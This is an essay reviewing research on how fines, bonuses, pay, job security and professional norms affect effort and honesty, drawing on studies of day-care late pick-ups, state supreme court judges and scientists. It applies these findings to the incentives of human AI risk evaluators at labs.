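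Suppose a new evaluator writes a careful note on each odd result she sees. She values the satisfaction of writing a note at $50 and would need $40 to make up for the tedium, so she writes them without a bonus. Her manager, who has supervised many evaluators, then offers her $15 a note. She wonders why he thinks a bonus is necessary, concludes that most people must find the notes pointless, and comes to value the satisfaction at only $30. She keeps writing them because the satisfaction and the bonus together are worth $45 to her. When the lab drops the bonus a year later, she stops, because the satisfaction alone doesn't make up for the tedium. If the bonus had been $5, she would have stopped as soon as it was introduced, because the total would have been only $35.

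The example follows their general conclusion that such rewards are weak motivators in the short run and can do harm in the long run. It also shows why crowding out is hard to detect while a scheme is running. The argument is weaker for an experienced evaluator, who knows more about the work than her manager does and has less to learn from the offer.

*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) provides the best-known field evidence, from a study of late pick-ups at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, over 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four o'clock, and a teacher had to stay behind with any child whose parents were late. The parents' contract didn't mention lateness. After four weeks, six centres chosen at random announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more. A babysitter at the time earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. The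 six centres dropped the fine at the start of week 17.

| Average late pick-ups per centre per week | Weeks 1–4 (no fine) | Weeks 5–16 (fine in six centres) | Weeks 17–20 (fine removed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness among parents doubled after the fine was introduced and stayed high after it was removed. Many readers take this to mean that parents had felt a duty to the teachers to be on time, but the fine led them to see extra care as a service they could buy, and removing it did not restore their sense of duty.

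Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation that doesn't involve norms. Before the fine, parents didn't know what would happen if they were late too often, and some may have feared that the centre would expel their child. Once the fine was introduced, they learned that the penalty was probably no worse than 10 shekels. This would explain why lateness climbed over several weeks, as parents tested how much the centres would tolerate, and why it didn't fall afterwards. Similarly, an evaluator who vaguely fears that a careless report might ruin her reputation could be relieved to learn that the penalty is a fixed deduction of $500 for each missed fault.

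Rubinstein (2005), in *Discussion of 'Behavioral Economics'*, an essay excerpted by Econlib, complained that nobody had checked the research assistants' records for accuracy and that he was not allowed to talk to the teachers. Gneezy and Rustichini (2005), in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, then reported a repeat of the study at ten centres over 18 weeks, with some changes that Rubinstein had suggested. The managers agreed to let him telephone them about it. Lateness again rose in the six centres with a fine, and it rose further after the fine ended. The new records tracked individual families and showed a larger increase among those who had often been late before. The fine may therefore have had little effect on parents who took punctuality seriously.

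The repeat study resolves some of the doubts about record-keeping, although the same two researchers ran it. It doesn't show that fines usually backfire. People who read about a day-care fine in a survey tend to say it would make them more punctual, though their answers are weak evidence of how they would act.

A French town also got the opposite result in practice. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, studied Asnières-sur-Seine, near Paris, which began fining late parents at its 32 children's centres in January 2013. Late pick-ups fell by nearly 40%, from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. The town had included parents in the working group that designed the scheme, and it justified the fine by the trouble that lateness caused staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort.

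This was a before-and-after comparison in one town, where only about 0.6% of pick-ups had been late before the fine, and it can't show which feature mattered. Both explanations of the Haifa result fit it, because the town presented the fine as a defence of a duty and also made clear to parents that something worse than a fine was possible. Deschamps and Pénin add that the duty to be punctual is partly reciprocal, because parents keep to it on the understanding that others do. If enough parents see latecomers go unpunished, a new norm that tolerates lateness can replace the old one. A sanction can then protect a norm, provided people see it as a judgement on the conduct rather than a price for it.

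Experiments reviewed by Deschamps and Pénin also suggest that the size of a reward matters. In studies of blood donation among students, moderate payments reduced how much blood students offered, and larger ones increased it again. In other work by Gneezy and Rustichini, children collecting money for charity brought in less when they earned a small commission than when they earned nothing. A larger commission closed most of the gap, but not all of it. A large enough bonus can make up for much of the motivation it destroys. That helps an employer who can measure results, as the car-glass company Safelite could, but not one who relied on workers' own motivation because results could not be measured.

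### Whether good pay attracts the wrong people

Crowding out concerns people who already have the job, but pay also influences who applies. Many public service employers have worried that high salaries attract people who want the money. The economic argument for this depends on how motivation relates to earning power. If the two are unrelated, higher pay brings in able people with less interest in the work, but if abler people also tend to be more motivated, higher pay attracts applicants who are both abler and more motivated.

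Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, tested this when Mexico's government recruited agents to work in some of its poorest municipalities. Adverts at 106 recruitment sites offered a monthly wage of either 3,750 or 5,000 pesos, chosen at random. Applicants at the higher-wage sites had earned 22% more in their previous jobs and scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on an intelligence test. They also scored slightly higher, by 0.09, on a standardised index of motivation for public service.

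That index came from a questionnaire that people filled in while applying for the job. Their reported behaviour was less flattering than the index, as about 61% of applicants at the low-wage sites had done charity work in the past year, compared with 51% at the high-wage sites. The two groups did not differ in volunteering or on tests of integrity. The experiment gives little support to the fear that raising pay by a third drives away motivated people, but the researchers did not follow the applicants to see who worked better.

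In *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (2020), Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues followed newly recruited community health workers in Zambia into their jobs. Recruitment took place in 48 districts. In half of them, chosen at random, posters promised a career in the health service, while in the others they stressed service to the community. All the recruits then trained together for a year and learned of the same career prospects. Any later difference in performance therefore probably came from who had applied (a selection effect) and not from incentives on the job.

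The career posters attracted applicants who were, on average, more able and less concerned with helping others. But the people hired through them were more able and just as concerned with helping others. They made 29% more household visits and held twice as many community meetings. In the areas they served, the share of young children who were underweight fell by 25%.

Ashraf and colleagues' explanation is that a very able person can usually earn more elsewhere, so if she applies to be a village health worker, she probably cares about the village. The selection panels gave most weight to ability, so they chose these applicants. If they had chosen at random, they would have hired able but less caring workers. The result has limits, and Ashraf and colleagues cite one contrary case. Deserranno (2019) found that the prospect of higher earnings discouraged socially minded candidates from applying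 to a charity whose workers both promoted health and sold goods.

These experiments improved modestly paid jobs; the one in Zambia started at about $290 a month. Their reassuring result depends partly on able applicants giving something up to take the job. When an employer pays more than the alternatives, applying is no longer evidence of dedication, and the employer must assess motives another way. The experiments also measured concern for others rather than impartiality, and a candidate can care deeply about the public and still be a poor judge of evidence she dislikes.

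### Whose interests a norm serves

A rule can be a professional norm regardless of who benefits from it. The US National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members, in its code, to compete on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 and held that the ban broke competition law. Engineers had learned the rule and enforced it on one another like any other norm, and it also kept their fees up.

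Sociologists and economists who distrust the professions see this as typical. The long training that instils pride also keeps out competitors. The power to exclude careless members can also be used against members who charge less or criticise colleagues in public. Because outsiders can't judge the work, they can't easily tell whether a standard protects them or the profession's income.

Members also protect one another. DesRoches, Rao and colleagues (2010) surveyed American doctors about impaired or incompetent colleagues. Only 64% fully agreed that doctors should report them. Of the 17% who had direct knowledge of an incompetent colleague, a third said they had not reported that person. This is a hard test of a norm, because a doctor who reports gains nothing and may lose a friend. The reporting rate was higher than self-interest alone would predict, but much lower than the profession publicly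 promises.

A professional's effort also depends on money. Ash and MacLeod cite a study by Mas (2006), which found that police officers performed better after arbitrators had ruled in their favour. Norms may let an employer do without bonuses, but people who think their pay is unfair can withdraw the effort that their contracts don't require.

An employer or regulator who relies on a profession's norms should therefore ask what the norms reward, and shouldn't leave the answer entirely to the profession. Norms can still genuinely motivate people, since the Pennsylvania surgeons improved when they had little to gain financially.

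### When norms should hold

The evidence is uneven. Kolstad's surgeons support the importance of comparison with peers, and the work on police and judges supports control over one's own tasks. The case for long training and for a power to exclude rests more on theory and on the example of the established professions. With that reservation, a norm should be most likely to keep people working carefully and reporting honestly when:

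- members train for long enough to recognise good work and to care about producing it, and much of that training takes place outside the company that employs them;
- peers can inspect the work itself, including searches that found nothing, and have a reason to do so;
- the occupation can exclude people who break the norm, and an employer can't easily exclude people for keeping it;
- members control enough of their time to do what the norm requires, even close to a deadline;
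- members see that most of their colleagues comply, and that those who don't suffer for it;
- no small bonus or fixed penalty has put a price on the conduct in question;
- the norm benefits the people who rely on the work, and someone outside the occupation is able to check that it does.

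## Judges: performance with fixed pay and secure posts

Judges on the supreme courts of American states meet most of these conditions. They join the court after decades in the law, usually in their early fifties. Colleagues read their work, and later judges have to use it. They also have some insulation, which is the protection of a person's pay, post and freedom to speak from those who gain or lose by that person's findings. A profession can't supply insulation on its own.

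Federal judges in the United States are the clearest case of fixed pay and secure posts. The Constitution lets them keep their posts "during good behavior", which usually means until they die or choose to leave. A company that loses a case can appeal, but it can't cut the judge's pay or have her dismissed.

State judges also earn fixed salaries, but their posts are less secure. Between 1947 and 1994, only a few states let supreme court judges serve without facing reappointment. The others made them face voters, the governor or the legislature every few years. Some elections were contested, meaning a rival could run. In uncontested elections, voters could only keep or remove the sitting judge, and they removed only the worst. States changed these rules at different times, so researchers can compare the same judge's work with more and less protection.

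### How a judge divides her time

Ash and MacLeod collected the published decisions of all 1,636 judges who served on these courts from 1947 to 1994. After excluding brief orders and unsigned opinions, they had 387,905 majority opinions, in which a judge explains the court's ruling. Each year, the average judge wrote about 25 of these and some 64,000 words in all. The judges received no bonuses for this effort, and hopes of promotion can't explain much of it, since only about 4% of them ever moved up.

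In Ash and MacLeod's model, a judge has a fixed number of hours, T, to divide among leisure (L), judging (J) and outside activities (A), such as campaigning, lecturing and writing books. In its simplest form, her satisfaction is

U = Lˣ · Jʸ · Aᶻ, with L + J + A = T

The exponents x, y and z show how strongly her satisfaction responds to more time on each activity. They depend partly on her tastes, which the model holds fixed, and partly on her circumstances, which a reform can change. She does best by dividing her hours in proportion to the exponents, so her time on judging is

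J = T · y/(x + y + z)

Suppose a judge has 100 waking hours a week, and her weights on leisure (x), judging (y) and outside activities such as campaigning (z) are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. She takes 50 hours of leisure, judges for 40 and campaigns for 10. If the state abolishes elections and she has no other outside activity, z falls to zero. She then judges for about 44 hours and takes the other 56 as leisure. A judge with no interest in the work (y = 0) would take all the extra time as leisure. So if judges' work improves when a reform gives them more time, that is evidence that they care about the work.

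If the court can choose its cases, a judge will drop minor ones to make time for those she finds important, even though the minor ones may matter a great deal to the people involved.

### What judges did when conditions changed

Ash and MacLeod compared each judge's work before and after reforms, allowing for national changes and trends in each state. For election years, they compared judges facing election with colleagues on the same court who were not. The table gives their estimates for all states combined. "Uncertain" marks estimates they could not distinguish from zero.

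| Change | Judges affected | Opinions written | Positive citations per opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| New intermediate court | 139 in 22 states | −15% | +9% |
| Longer term of office | 35 in 5 states | −11% (uncertain) | +5% (uncertain) |
| Salary 10% higher | 868 in 50 states | about 0 (uncertain) | about 0 (uncertain) |
| Contested election year | 702 in 35 states | −7% | −3% |
| Uncontested election year | 277 in 18 states | +6% (uncertain) | about 0 (uncertain) |

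The intermediate courts heard most appeals first, which reduced the supreme courts' workload. The supreme court judges could have taken the extra time as leisure. They wrote fewer opinions, but each was about 11% longer, so the total number of words hardly fell. Each opinion also referred to 12% more earlier cases. The effects were larger where judges had full discretion over which cases to hear. These judges wrote 25% fewer opinions, and each opinion received 12% more positive citations. Where judges had to hear many of the appeals, the number of opinions barely changed.

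Some of this improvement may only mean that judges stopped hearing minor cases, which few people would have cited anyway. To check, Ash and MacLeod looked at each judge's five most cited opinions from each year. In the states with full discretion, these became about 8% longer, and there was weaker evidence that they were better researched, but later judges cited them no more often than before. Most of the rise in citations therefore probably came from dropping minor cases. The extra work on major cases is better evidence of motivation than the rise in citations.

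Daniel Chen raised further doubts in a 2015 discussion of the study. In Chen's reading of the graphs, citations had begun to rise before the new courts opened and showed no sharp break when they did. The new courts also wrote opinions, which could cite the supreme court and inflate its count. Lawyers may have begun to file better briefs, and the judges' clerks also had more time. Citations from other states, which the new courts can't have produced, also rose by about 4%. This partly addresses the concern about inflated counts, but not the one about earlier trends.

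The evidence on longer terms is thin. It comes from five states, and one of them, Louisiana, shortened its terms, which Ash and MacLeod treated as the reverse of lengthening them. Later judges discussed and quoted opinions written under longer terms about 7% to 8% more often, but the rise in all positive citations could be due to chance. Still, there was no clear sign that judges put in less effort when they faced voters less often.

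Election years provide a better test, because the study covers 1,327 occasions on which a judge's post came up for contested election. In those years, the judges wrote about 9% fewer words than usual. Their research per opinion did not measurably change, so they seem to have maintained the quality of their work while producing less of it. There was no such decline when the election was uncontested. Chen asks whether colleagues gave easier cases to judges who were campaigning, or whether judges put off difficult cases until after the vote. Either would change the interpretation of the drop in output, but not the finding that judges did not produce more work when they risked losing office.

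### Why higher pay helped only some judges

Judges in states that paid more wrote opinions that were cited much more often. But when Ash and MacLeod followed individual judges as their real salaries changed between 1974 and 1994, the relationship disappeared. The states that paid well probably differed in other ways, including in the judges they attracted.

In states where judges had full discretion over their cases, a 10% salary increase was associated with about 3% more positive citations per opinion, though the evidence for this was weak. In other states, higher pay was associated with slightly fewer citations, if anything. The evidence that the two groups of states differed was stronger.

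Ash and MacLeod explain this with a model in which a higher salary makes outside income less important to a judge, so she spends less time pursuing it and more on whatever she values most. If she can choose interesting cases, she spends much of the extra time judging, but if she must hear whatever arrives, she may prefer to spend it at home. The explanation works only if judges have outside activities they can give up, but rules of conduct generally forbid them paid work as private lawyers or arbitrators. States also didn't grant discretion over cases at random, so something else about the states that granted it could explain the difference.

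A 10% raise improved judges' performance by about 3% whether or not their posts were secure. This suggests that judges were not working harder to keep a better-paid job, because raises would then have helped more where they could easily lose their posts. Ash and MacLeod could not rule out that judges worked harder out of gratitude, though they note that in most studies such gratitude fades within days or even hours.

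Other studies also found little effect of pay. Choi, Gulati and Posner (2009), in *Are Judges Overpaid?*, compared state supreme courts over three years and found only mixed evidence that better-paid judges perform better. Baker (2008), in *Should We Pay Federal Circuit Judges More?*, compared federal appeals judges' salaries with what law firm partners earned in their home states. Judges who gave up more money were no slower in controversial cases and voted no differently in them, and their opinions were cited as often. They dissented slightly less often, but the difference was too small to matter in practice. Baker adds in a Los Angeles Times article, *A raise that's hard to justify*, that some of these judges had given up a fortune to take the job.

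The average pay of partners is a rough guide to what a particular judge could have earned, so a small effect would be hard to detect. All these judges had respectable salaries that didn't depend on their rulings. The studies suggest that raising such a salary does little to improve performance. They can't show what would happen if judges were poor, or if their pay rose when they ruled for one side.

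### Protection works differently for different people

The way a state chooses its judges also affects how they work. *Reducing Partisanship in Judicial Elections Can Improve Judge Quality* (Ash and MacLeod, 2021) compared three methods of selection. Partisan elections show each candidate's party on the ballot, while nonpartisan elections leave it off. Under merit selection, a commission of experts, mainly senior lawyers and retired judges, nominates candidates and the governor appoints one.

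When a state changes how it chooses judges, those chosen under the old and new methods serve together for some years. They have the same salary and workload and face the same rules for keeping their posts, so a difference in their work probably comes from who they are. In *Selection and Incentive Effects of Elections*, an earlier version of the study, judges chosen by merit commissions scored about 0.45 standard deviations higher on citations per opinion than colleagues chosen in partisan elections. For those chosen in nonpartisan elections, the gap was about 0.3. The groups showed no reliable difference in how much they wrote.

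These results depend on which judges and states are included. The advantage of nonpartisan elections disappears if the comparison includes only judges chosen within five years of the reform. The advantage of merit commissions becomes uncertain if either Indiana or Oklahoma is left out. An early draft, *The Performance of Elected Officials*, ranked judges chosen by merit commissions above those chosen in nonpartisan elections, but later versions found no clear difference between them.

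Choi, Gulati and Posner (2010), in *Professionals or Politicians*, compared states from 1998 to 2000 and found a different trade-off. Appointed judges wrote opinions that were cited more often, but elected judges wrote more opinions. Someone waiting for a ruling might reasonably prefer the elected judges. Because the study compared different states over the same period, it can't show what would happen if a state changed how it selects judges.

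The most useful result for designing a protected post concerns judges who were already in office when their state replaced contested elections with uncontested ones. Citations per opinion rose by nearly 0.4 standard deviations among judges who had previously faced nonpartisan elections, but didn't rise among those who had faced partisan ones. Ash and MacLeod think the judges who had faced partisan elections cared less about quality and so had less use for the extra time. Another possibility is that partisan elections were less competitive, so abolishing them relieved little pressure. But judges who faced partisan elections also wrote less in election years, which suggests they did feel some pressure.

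If Ash and MacLeod are right, job security allows people to act on motives they already have. A lab would then get more careful work by giving secure posts to conscientious evaluators, but would benefit less from giving them to people who mainly wanted the title.

Job conditions can also influence who applies. Yu and Ash (2023), in *Political Polarization and Judicial Selection*, studied judges who worked between 1965 and 1994. In states with partisan elections, judges who joined the bench when voters were more polarised wrote decisions that were cited more often. Yu and Ash suggest that polarised voters choose by party whatever the candidates do, so candidates have less reason to campaign hard, and the post appeals more to people who like judging and dislike campaigning.

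### The cost of security without a limit

State supreme courts performed better after states forced judges to retire at a fixed age, which suggests that job protection does not always help. Ash and MacLeod (2024), in *Mandatory Retirement for Judges Improved the Performance of US State Supreme Courts*, studied fourteen states that introduced a retirement age of 70, 72 or 75. Over the next eight years, positive citations to the courts' opinions rose by about 25% to 30% compared with states that made no such change. The courts also published more opinions, although they did not receive more cases.

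Judges' performance declined with age, but not by enough to explain the improvement. The reforms made the average judge about four years younger, and each additional year of age reduced citations by about 1%, so the drop in age would account for a rise of only about 4%. The reforms mainly removed the oldest judges, whose performance declined faster, and allowing for this raises the figure to about 8%, a third of the main estimate. Both estimates are imprecise, however, and the reforms' total effect could plausibly be as low as about 10%.

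Ash and MacLeod found some evidence for two further causes. In many states, the chief justice could invite retired judges back to hear some cases, and seems to have chosen the better judges. Judges who served both before and after the reform also did more, and citations to their work rose by roughly 20%. They may have spent less time helping older colleagues. Courts also tended to give every judge the same number of opinions to write, so the slowest member may have limited everyone's output.

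If the courts did hold back their faster judges in this way, a professional norm was limiting effort. Equal shares of work are fair among colleagues and may prevent quarrels, but they can mean that the court does less for the public than its judges could.

The study shows that a post can be too secure, but not that secure judges become lazy. The judges' abilities declined, and nobody could easily tell them to retire. A retirement age solves this problem without weakening judges' independence, because it applies to all of them regardless of their rulings. Elections and reappointment by the governor also end some careers, but they let voters or the governor punish judges for unwelcome decisions.

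An evaluator's skills could become outdated long before she reached 70. The knowledge needed for judging changes slowly, while a method for testing AI models may stop working when the next model is released. A lab that gave evaluators permanent posts would therefore need a way to move people out of the role without basing the decision on whether managers liked their findings.

### Whether citations measure quality

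Most of this evidence depends on citations, which have some clear advantages. Judges cite an earlier opinion because it helps to settle a new case. Judges in other states don't have to follow it, so their citations suggest that they found it useful. Its author also has little opportunity to influence the count, because most citations arrive after the author has left. The median citation comes ten years after the opinion, and the average judge serves for about twelve years.

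Ash and MacLeod also compared citations with ratings of judges by state bar associations, which represent lawyers. Judges with more citations per opinion were more likely to have good ratings, but judges who wrote more were not. The comparison covered only 61 years of judges' work in three states.

Ash and MacLeod acknowledge that citations measure an opinion's influence and usefulness rather than its correctness, so a heavily cited opinion can still be wrong. Courts must often follow precedents they dislike, and an opinion on a common question will attract more citations than an equally good one on a rare question. After the new intermediate courts opened, negative citations per opinion rose by about 8%, nearly as much as positive ones. This may be because the judges were bolder, more influential, or more often mistaken.

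Correctness matters most in a risk evaluator's report. If many colleagues reuse her test, it is probably convenient and well explained, but it may still miss the dangerous behaviour.

### Better motives or more time

Removing an election gives a judge more free time and also removes the threat of being voted out. The studies can't fully separate the two effects. Ash and MacLeod emphasise time, since their model assumes that a judge's tastes stay the same. On that view, a longer term frees her from campaigning, and how she uses the extra hours depends on how conscientious she already is.

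Elections are also a poor example of an incentive for good work. Voters rarely read judicial opinions, so a judge who wants to stay in office has to spend time on voters that she could have spent on cases. The results show that removing a distracting incentive does little harm, but not that removing one that rewards good work would be harmless. Windscreen installers, whose output is easy to check, worked faster once their pay depended on it.

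It is also unclear why the judges cared about their work. In their 2015 study, Ash and MacLeod argued that judges were not pursuing citations for their own sake, because looking them up meant searching through large printed volumes. In the retirement study, however, they say that judges can see their citation counts and, like academics, want them to rise. The judges' effort could therefore come from pride in the work, a wish for colleagues' respect or concern about how later generations will see them. An employer needs to know which, because people who work for respect may stop trying if nobody can read what they write.

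### Effort is not impartiality

The evidence so far is mostly about effort, because a judge who always ruled for employers could still write long, well-researched opinions and collect many citations.

Other studies that Ash and MacLeod cite deal with bias more directly. Shepherd (2009) found that state supreme court judges tended to favour litigants affiliated with the governor or legislature that would decide on their reappointment. Gordon and Huber (2007) found that elections led judges to give harsher criminal sentences, and Tabarrok and Helland (1999) found that elections increased the damages courts awarded to injured people. These findings support protecting judges from having to please voters or politicians to keep their posts.

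Some historical evidence also suggests that outsiders value this protection. Klerman and Mahoney (2005) found that share prices in eighteenth-century England rose unusually fast when new laws gave judges higher salaries. Investors may have expected fairer courts, but share prices can't show whether judges ruled differently.

Judges with secure posts can still follow their own opinions. Ash and MacLeod describe research finding that federal judges, who can't lose their posts over a ruling, tend to decide cases in line with the politics of the president who appointed them. Some judges also time their retirement so that a president or governor from their own side can choose the successor.

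An evaluator with a secure post would have less to fear from her managers, but she would still bring her own beliefs about how dangerous AI is. If a lab could choose the evaluator, it could seek reassuring findings without threatening her, by appointing someone already inclined to think the danger is low. A secure post therefore protects impartiality only if the people who choose the evaluator have no strong interest in what she finds.

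### What would carry over to a lab

A fixed salary is the easiest feature of a judge's job to copy, but probably not the most important. Judges publish signed opinions that explain their reasoning, so a careless argument stays on record under the judge's name, and the losing side has a strong incentive to attack it. By contrast, an evaluator's report on an unreleased model may never leave the company, and much of the evaluator's best work may be a search that found nothing.

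Judges also have to use earlier opinions. If a state supreme court writes a confused ruling, lower courts must work out what it means, so other judges notice poor work and suffer from it. An AI evaluator's report usually informs one decision about one model. If colleagues don't use her methods on the next model, they may never learn whether the work was sound.

An evaluator with much of her wealth in her employer's stock would have a financial stake in the outcome, even if she had a generous salary and a secure post. Judges normally have no such stake.

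The discretion that seemed to help judges is harder to transfer to AI evaluators. A supreme court can decline a minor appeal because a lower court has already ruled on it, but if an evaluator declines to investigate a minor oddity, perhaps nobody else will. She needs enough freedom to follow up missing log entries, but the lab also needs someone to run the dull tests. A court can also postpone most of its work for a month if a case proves difficult, while an evaluator with a week until launch can't postpone her other tests.

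The largest difference between judges and evaluators may be their career prospects. Most supreme court judges are in the last post of a long career, and few have any prospect of promotion. A thirty-year-old evaluator may work for several more labs. A fixed term that nobody could shorten or renew would protect her from her current employer without keeping her in the role permanently, but as the term neared its end, she would have to start thinking about what her next employer wanted to hear.

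## Scientists: research freedom, bonuses and sponsors

A young scientist, like a young evaluator, will probably work for several employers, some of which will profit from particular results. Economists have measured what scientists give up for research freedom and how different kinds of funding affect what they produce. Medical researchers have measured how a study's conclusions differ when a company pays for it.

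### The norms of science

In *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), the sociologist Robert Merton described four norms, which he inferred from what scientists praise and condemn. Universalism, which requires scientists to judge a claim by the same standards whoever makes it, matters least here. Under the norm Merton called communism, discoveries belong to everyone, so a scientist should publish them and keep only the credit. Organised scepticism requires scientists to withhold judgement until they have examined the evidence, even on questions that governments, churches or businesses would prefer to leave alone. Disinterestedness requires them to keep private interests out of their findings.

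Merton thought scientists behaved honestly because other experts could catch a distorted result, not because they were unusually honest people. He warned that this protection weakens when scientists address people who can't judge the work. An evaluator who writes a confidential report is in that position, since most of her readers can't repeat her tests. Few people can hold her to the norm of disinterestedness, even if she believes in it as firmly as any academic.

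Merton's claim that fraud was virtually absent from science now looks too generous, as journals retract thousands of papers a year. Critics have also argued that scientists follow "counternorms", such as keeping work secret and defending their own theories. These objections weaken his description of scientists more than his explanation, which implies that misconduct is likely where nobody checks.

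### What scientists give up in order to publish

If scientists value open research, we would expect them to accept lower pay to do it. This is hard to see in ordinary salary data because the best scientists tend to get both more freedom and more money. Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, avoided this problem by comparing job offers made to the same person. He surveyed biologists finishing their first postdoctoral post and found 66 who had received more than one offer, for a total of 164 offers. For each offer, he recorded the salary, whether the employer allowed and encouraged publication, and whether the biologist could continue their existing research.

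When Stern compared job offers made to the same biologist, the ones with more scientific freedom came with lower salaries, even after he left out university jobs. Economists usually put the discount at about a fifth to a quarter of salary. Across the whole sample, though, employers who allowed more scientific freedom did not pay less.

The sample is small, and the comparison assumes that employers who allow publication don't differ in other ways that biologists care about. In a set of lecture slides, *Scientific workforce*, Williams (2015) adds that the biologists may have been thinking of their careers. A biologist who publishes now can show the papers to her next employer, so she may accept a lower salary partly to improve her later prospects.

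Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, asked more than 1,900 doctoral students in science and engineering how they would trade pay against publishing, and found large differences around the average. Some would hardly give up publishing at any price, but over a third of those most likely to look for research jobs in industry would give it up for no extra pay. The students who wanted the most money to give up publishing cared more about recognition from peers and contributing to society, and less about pay. Students who thought themselves very able, or who trained at leading universities, also wanted more.

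An employer that wants secrecy can therefore get it cheaply by hiring people who don't mind. In *The Price of Silence*, an earlier study of 1,400 junior life scientists, Sauermann and Roach warn that such an employer may end up with less able staff. A lab that kept its safety findings secret would also tend to attract evaluators who care little about what other scientists think, and who are therefore least influenced by peer judgement. The survey respondents had not yet taken the jobs, though, and some might miss publishing more than they expected.

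Why a scientist wants to publish also matters to her employer. Sauermann and Roach point out that a scientist who accepts lower pay because she believes in open science may keep accepting it, while one who is building a reputation may later ask for a higher salary or leave.

Freedom to publish does not always make researchers loyal to science, and able people will also accept lower pay for other kinds of freedom. According to ESMT Berlin's *Talented scientists and engineers join technology startups for love of the job*, very able graduates in startups earn roughly 20% less than their peers in established firms, and value autonomy and the chance to work on new technology. A lab can offer both without publishing its research.

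### Paying people to try something new

A researcher who tries an unfamiliar approach will often fail at first, so an employer who punishes failure will mostly get familiar work. Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, worked out what kind of contract avoids this. In each of the two periods in his model, an employee can idle, use a conventional method with a known chance of success, or try a new method with an unknown one. In the first period, the new method is less likely to succeed than the conventional one, but she learns by trying it whether to use it in the second.

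Suppose an evaluator's standard method of searching for hidden faults succeeds in half of all years. She thinks of a new method that will either work every year or never work, and she gives it a 35% chance of working. With the standard method, she can expect one success over two years (0.5 + 0.5). If she tries the new method first and returns to the standard one after a failure, she can expect 1.025 successes (0.35 + 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.5), so the new method is barely worth trying.

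Now suppose the lab dismisses anyone who has no success in the first year. She can then expect 0.70 successes with the new method (0.35 + 0.35) and 0.75 with the standard one (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5), so she chooses the standard method.

A bonus for success in the first year would have the same effect, because the standard method is more likely to earn it. Two successes in a row are a better sign that she explored, since they have a 35% chance with the new method and 25% with the standard one. In Manso's best contract for exploration, the employer pays her for succeeding twice or for succeeding after an early failure, but pays nothing for an early success that doesn't last.

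If a new method is very likely to fail at first, an early failure can be stronger evidence that someone tried it than two successes. The employer may then do best to reward early failure. Rewarding failure would also tempt people to idle, so the contract still has to include a large reward for later success.

The employer has to commit to such a contract from the start. Manso shows that a series of short contracts makes exploration more expensive and sometimes impossible. He also finds that the threat of dismissal discourages an employee from idling as well as from exploring, and that either effect can be larger.

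This recommendation differs from paying a flat salary, which economists usually justify by the multitask problem. In a laboratory experiment that Manso cites, participants explored more and found a better business strategy more often under a contract that tolerated early failure and rewarded later success than under a fixed wage or ordinary performance pay. A flat salary removes the penalty for exploring without giving the employee a reason to do it.

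Manso's contract requires the employer to recognise success eventually. A lab could do this for an evaluator who invents a test, because within a few years it would know whether other evaluators had adopted it, but not for an evaluator who spends two years searching thoroughly for a fault that isn't there. Manso suggests that companies can reward executives for late success with stock options that take a long time to vest. These options would suit an evaluator poorly because her discoveries may lower the lab's share price.

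### The Howard Hughes investigators

In 1980, the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them and advised him to drop the third, a plan to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put nearly all his effort into it anyway, knowing that he would lose his funding if it failed. It worked, and in 1984 the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." Capecchi shared a Nobel Prize for the research in 2007.

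*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) uses this story to introduce its comparison of two ways of funding biologists. The standard NIH grant lasts three to five years and pays for a specific project, and reviewers are unforgiving if it fails. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large private funder, chooses people instead of projects. It typically appoints them for five years, lets them change direction, and gives them detailed advice from leading scientists. If it ends an appointment, it keeps funding the laboratory for another two years.

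The institute ended about 15% of appointments at the first review and 28% of the rest at the second. A scientist's recent achievements clearly affected the decision only at the second review, which is close to the best policy in Manso's model.

Howard Hughes investigators are already outstanding when they start, so comparing them with ordinary biologists would show little. Azoulay and colleagues had no list of the candidates who narrowly missed selection, so they compared 73 investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 biologists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and still depended on other grants. They estimated how likely the institute was to choose each person, based on field, career age, grant income and earlier successes. They gave more weight to prize winners who closely resembled the investigators and dropped people who had no good match, which left 69 investigators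 and 348 prize winners. In their preferred estimates, they compared how each group's output changed after the appointments.

The appointments raised the number of papers the investigators published by 39%, the number among the most cited 5% in the field by 55%, and the number among the most cited 1% by 96%. The investigators and the prize winners performed similarly for about three years, and the investigators pulled clearly ahead only after four or five. The investigators also changed subject more, with about 10% less overlap between the keywords on their earlier and later papers than the prize winners had.

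The investigators published at least 39% more papers in total. They also published 35% more flops, meaning papers that did worse, after allowing for their age, than anything the investigators had written before their appointment. Azoulay and colleagues take the extra flops as a sign of riskier research, and as evidence that the institute wasn't simply picking scientists who were about to succeed. But given the increase in total papers, the investigators' rate of flops wasn't necessarily higher. The change in keywords is better evidence that they explored.

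The institute's generous budgets are another possible explanation, and its investigators published no more papers per dollar than NIH-funded scientists. Its selection panels may also have been good at spotting people who were about to branch out. The blog Nintil calls the effect perhaps too good to be true, and expresses doubt that a programme for a small elite would work as well on a larger scale.

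The study is still reasonable evidence that patient funding encourages exploration among people with an excellent record. A frontier lab would find it difficult to wait the four or five years that the biologists needed, because it may release several generations of models in that time, and some new test methods would be obsolete before the lab could judge them.

### Cash for publications

Several governments have tried the opposite approach, paying scientists quickly for a single success. In *Changing Incentives to Publish*, Franzoni, Scellato and Stephan (2011) studied 110,870 papers submitted to the journal *Science* between 2000 and 2009. The journal accepted 7.3% of them. Eleven of the 30 countries in the main analysis introduced a new reward for publishing during the decade.

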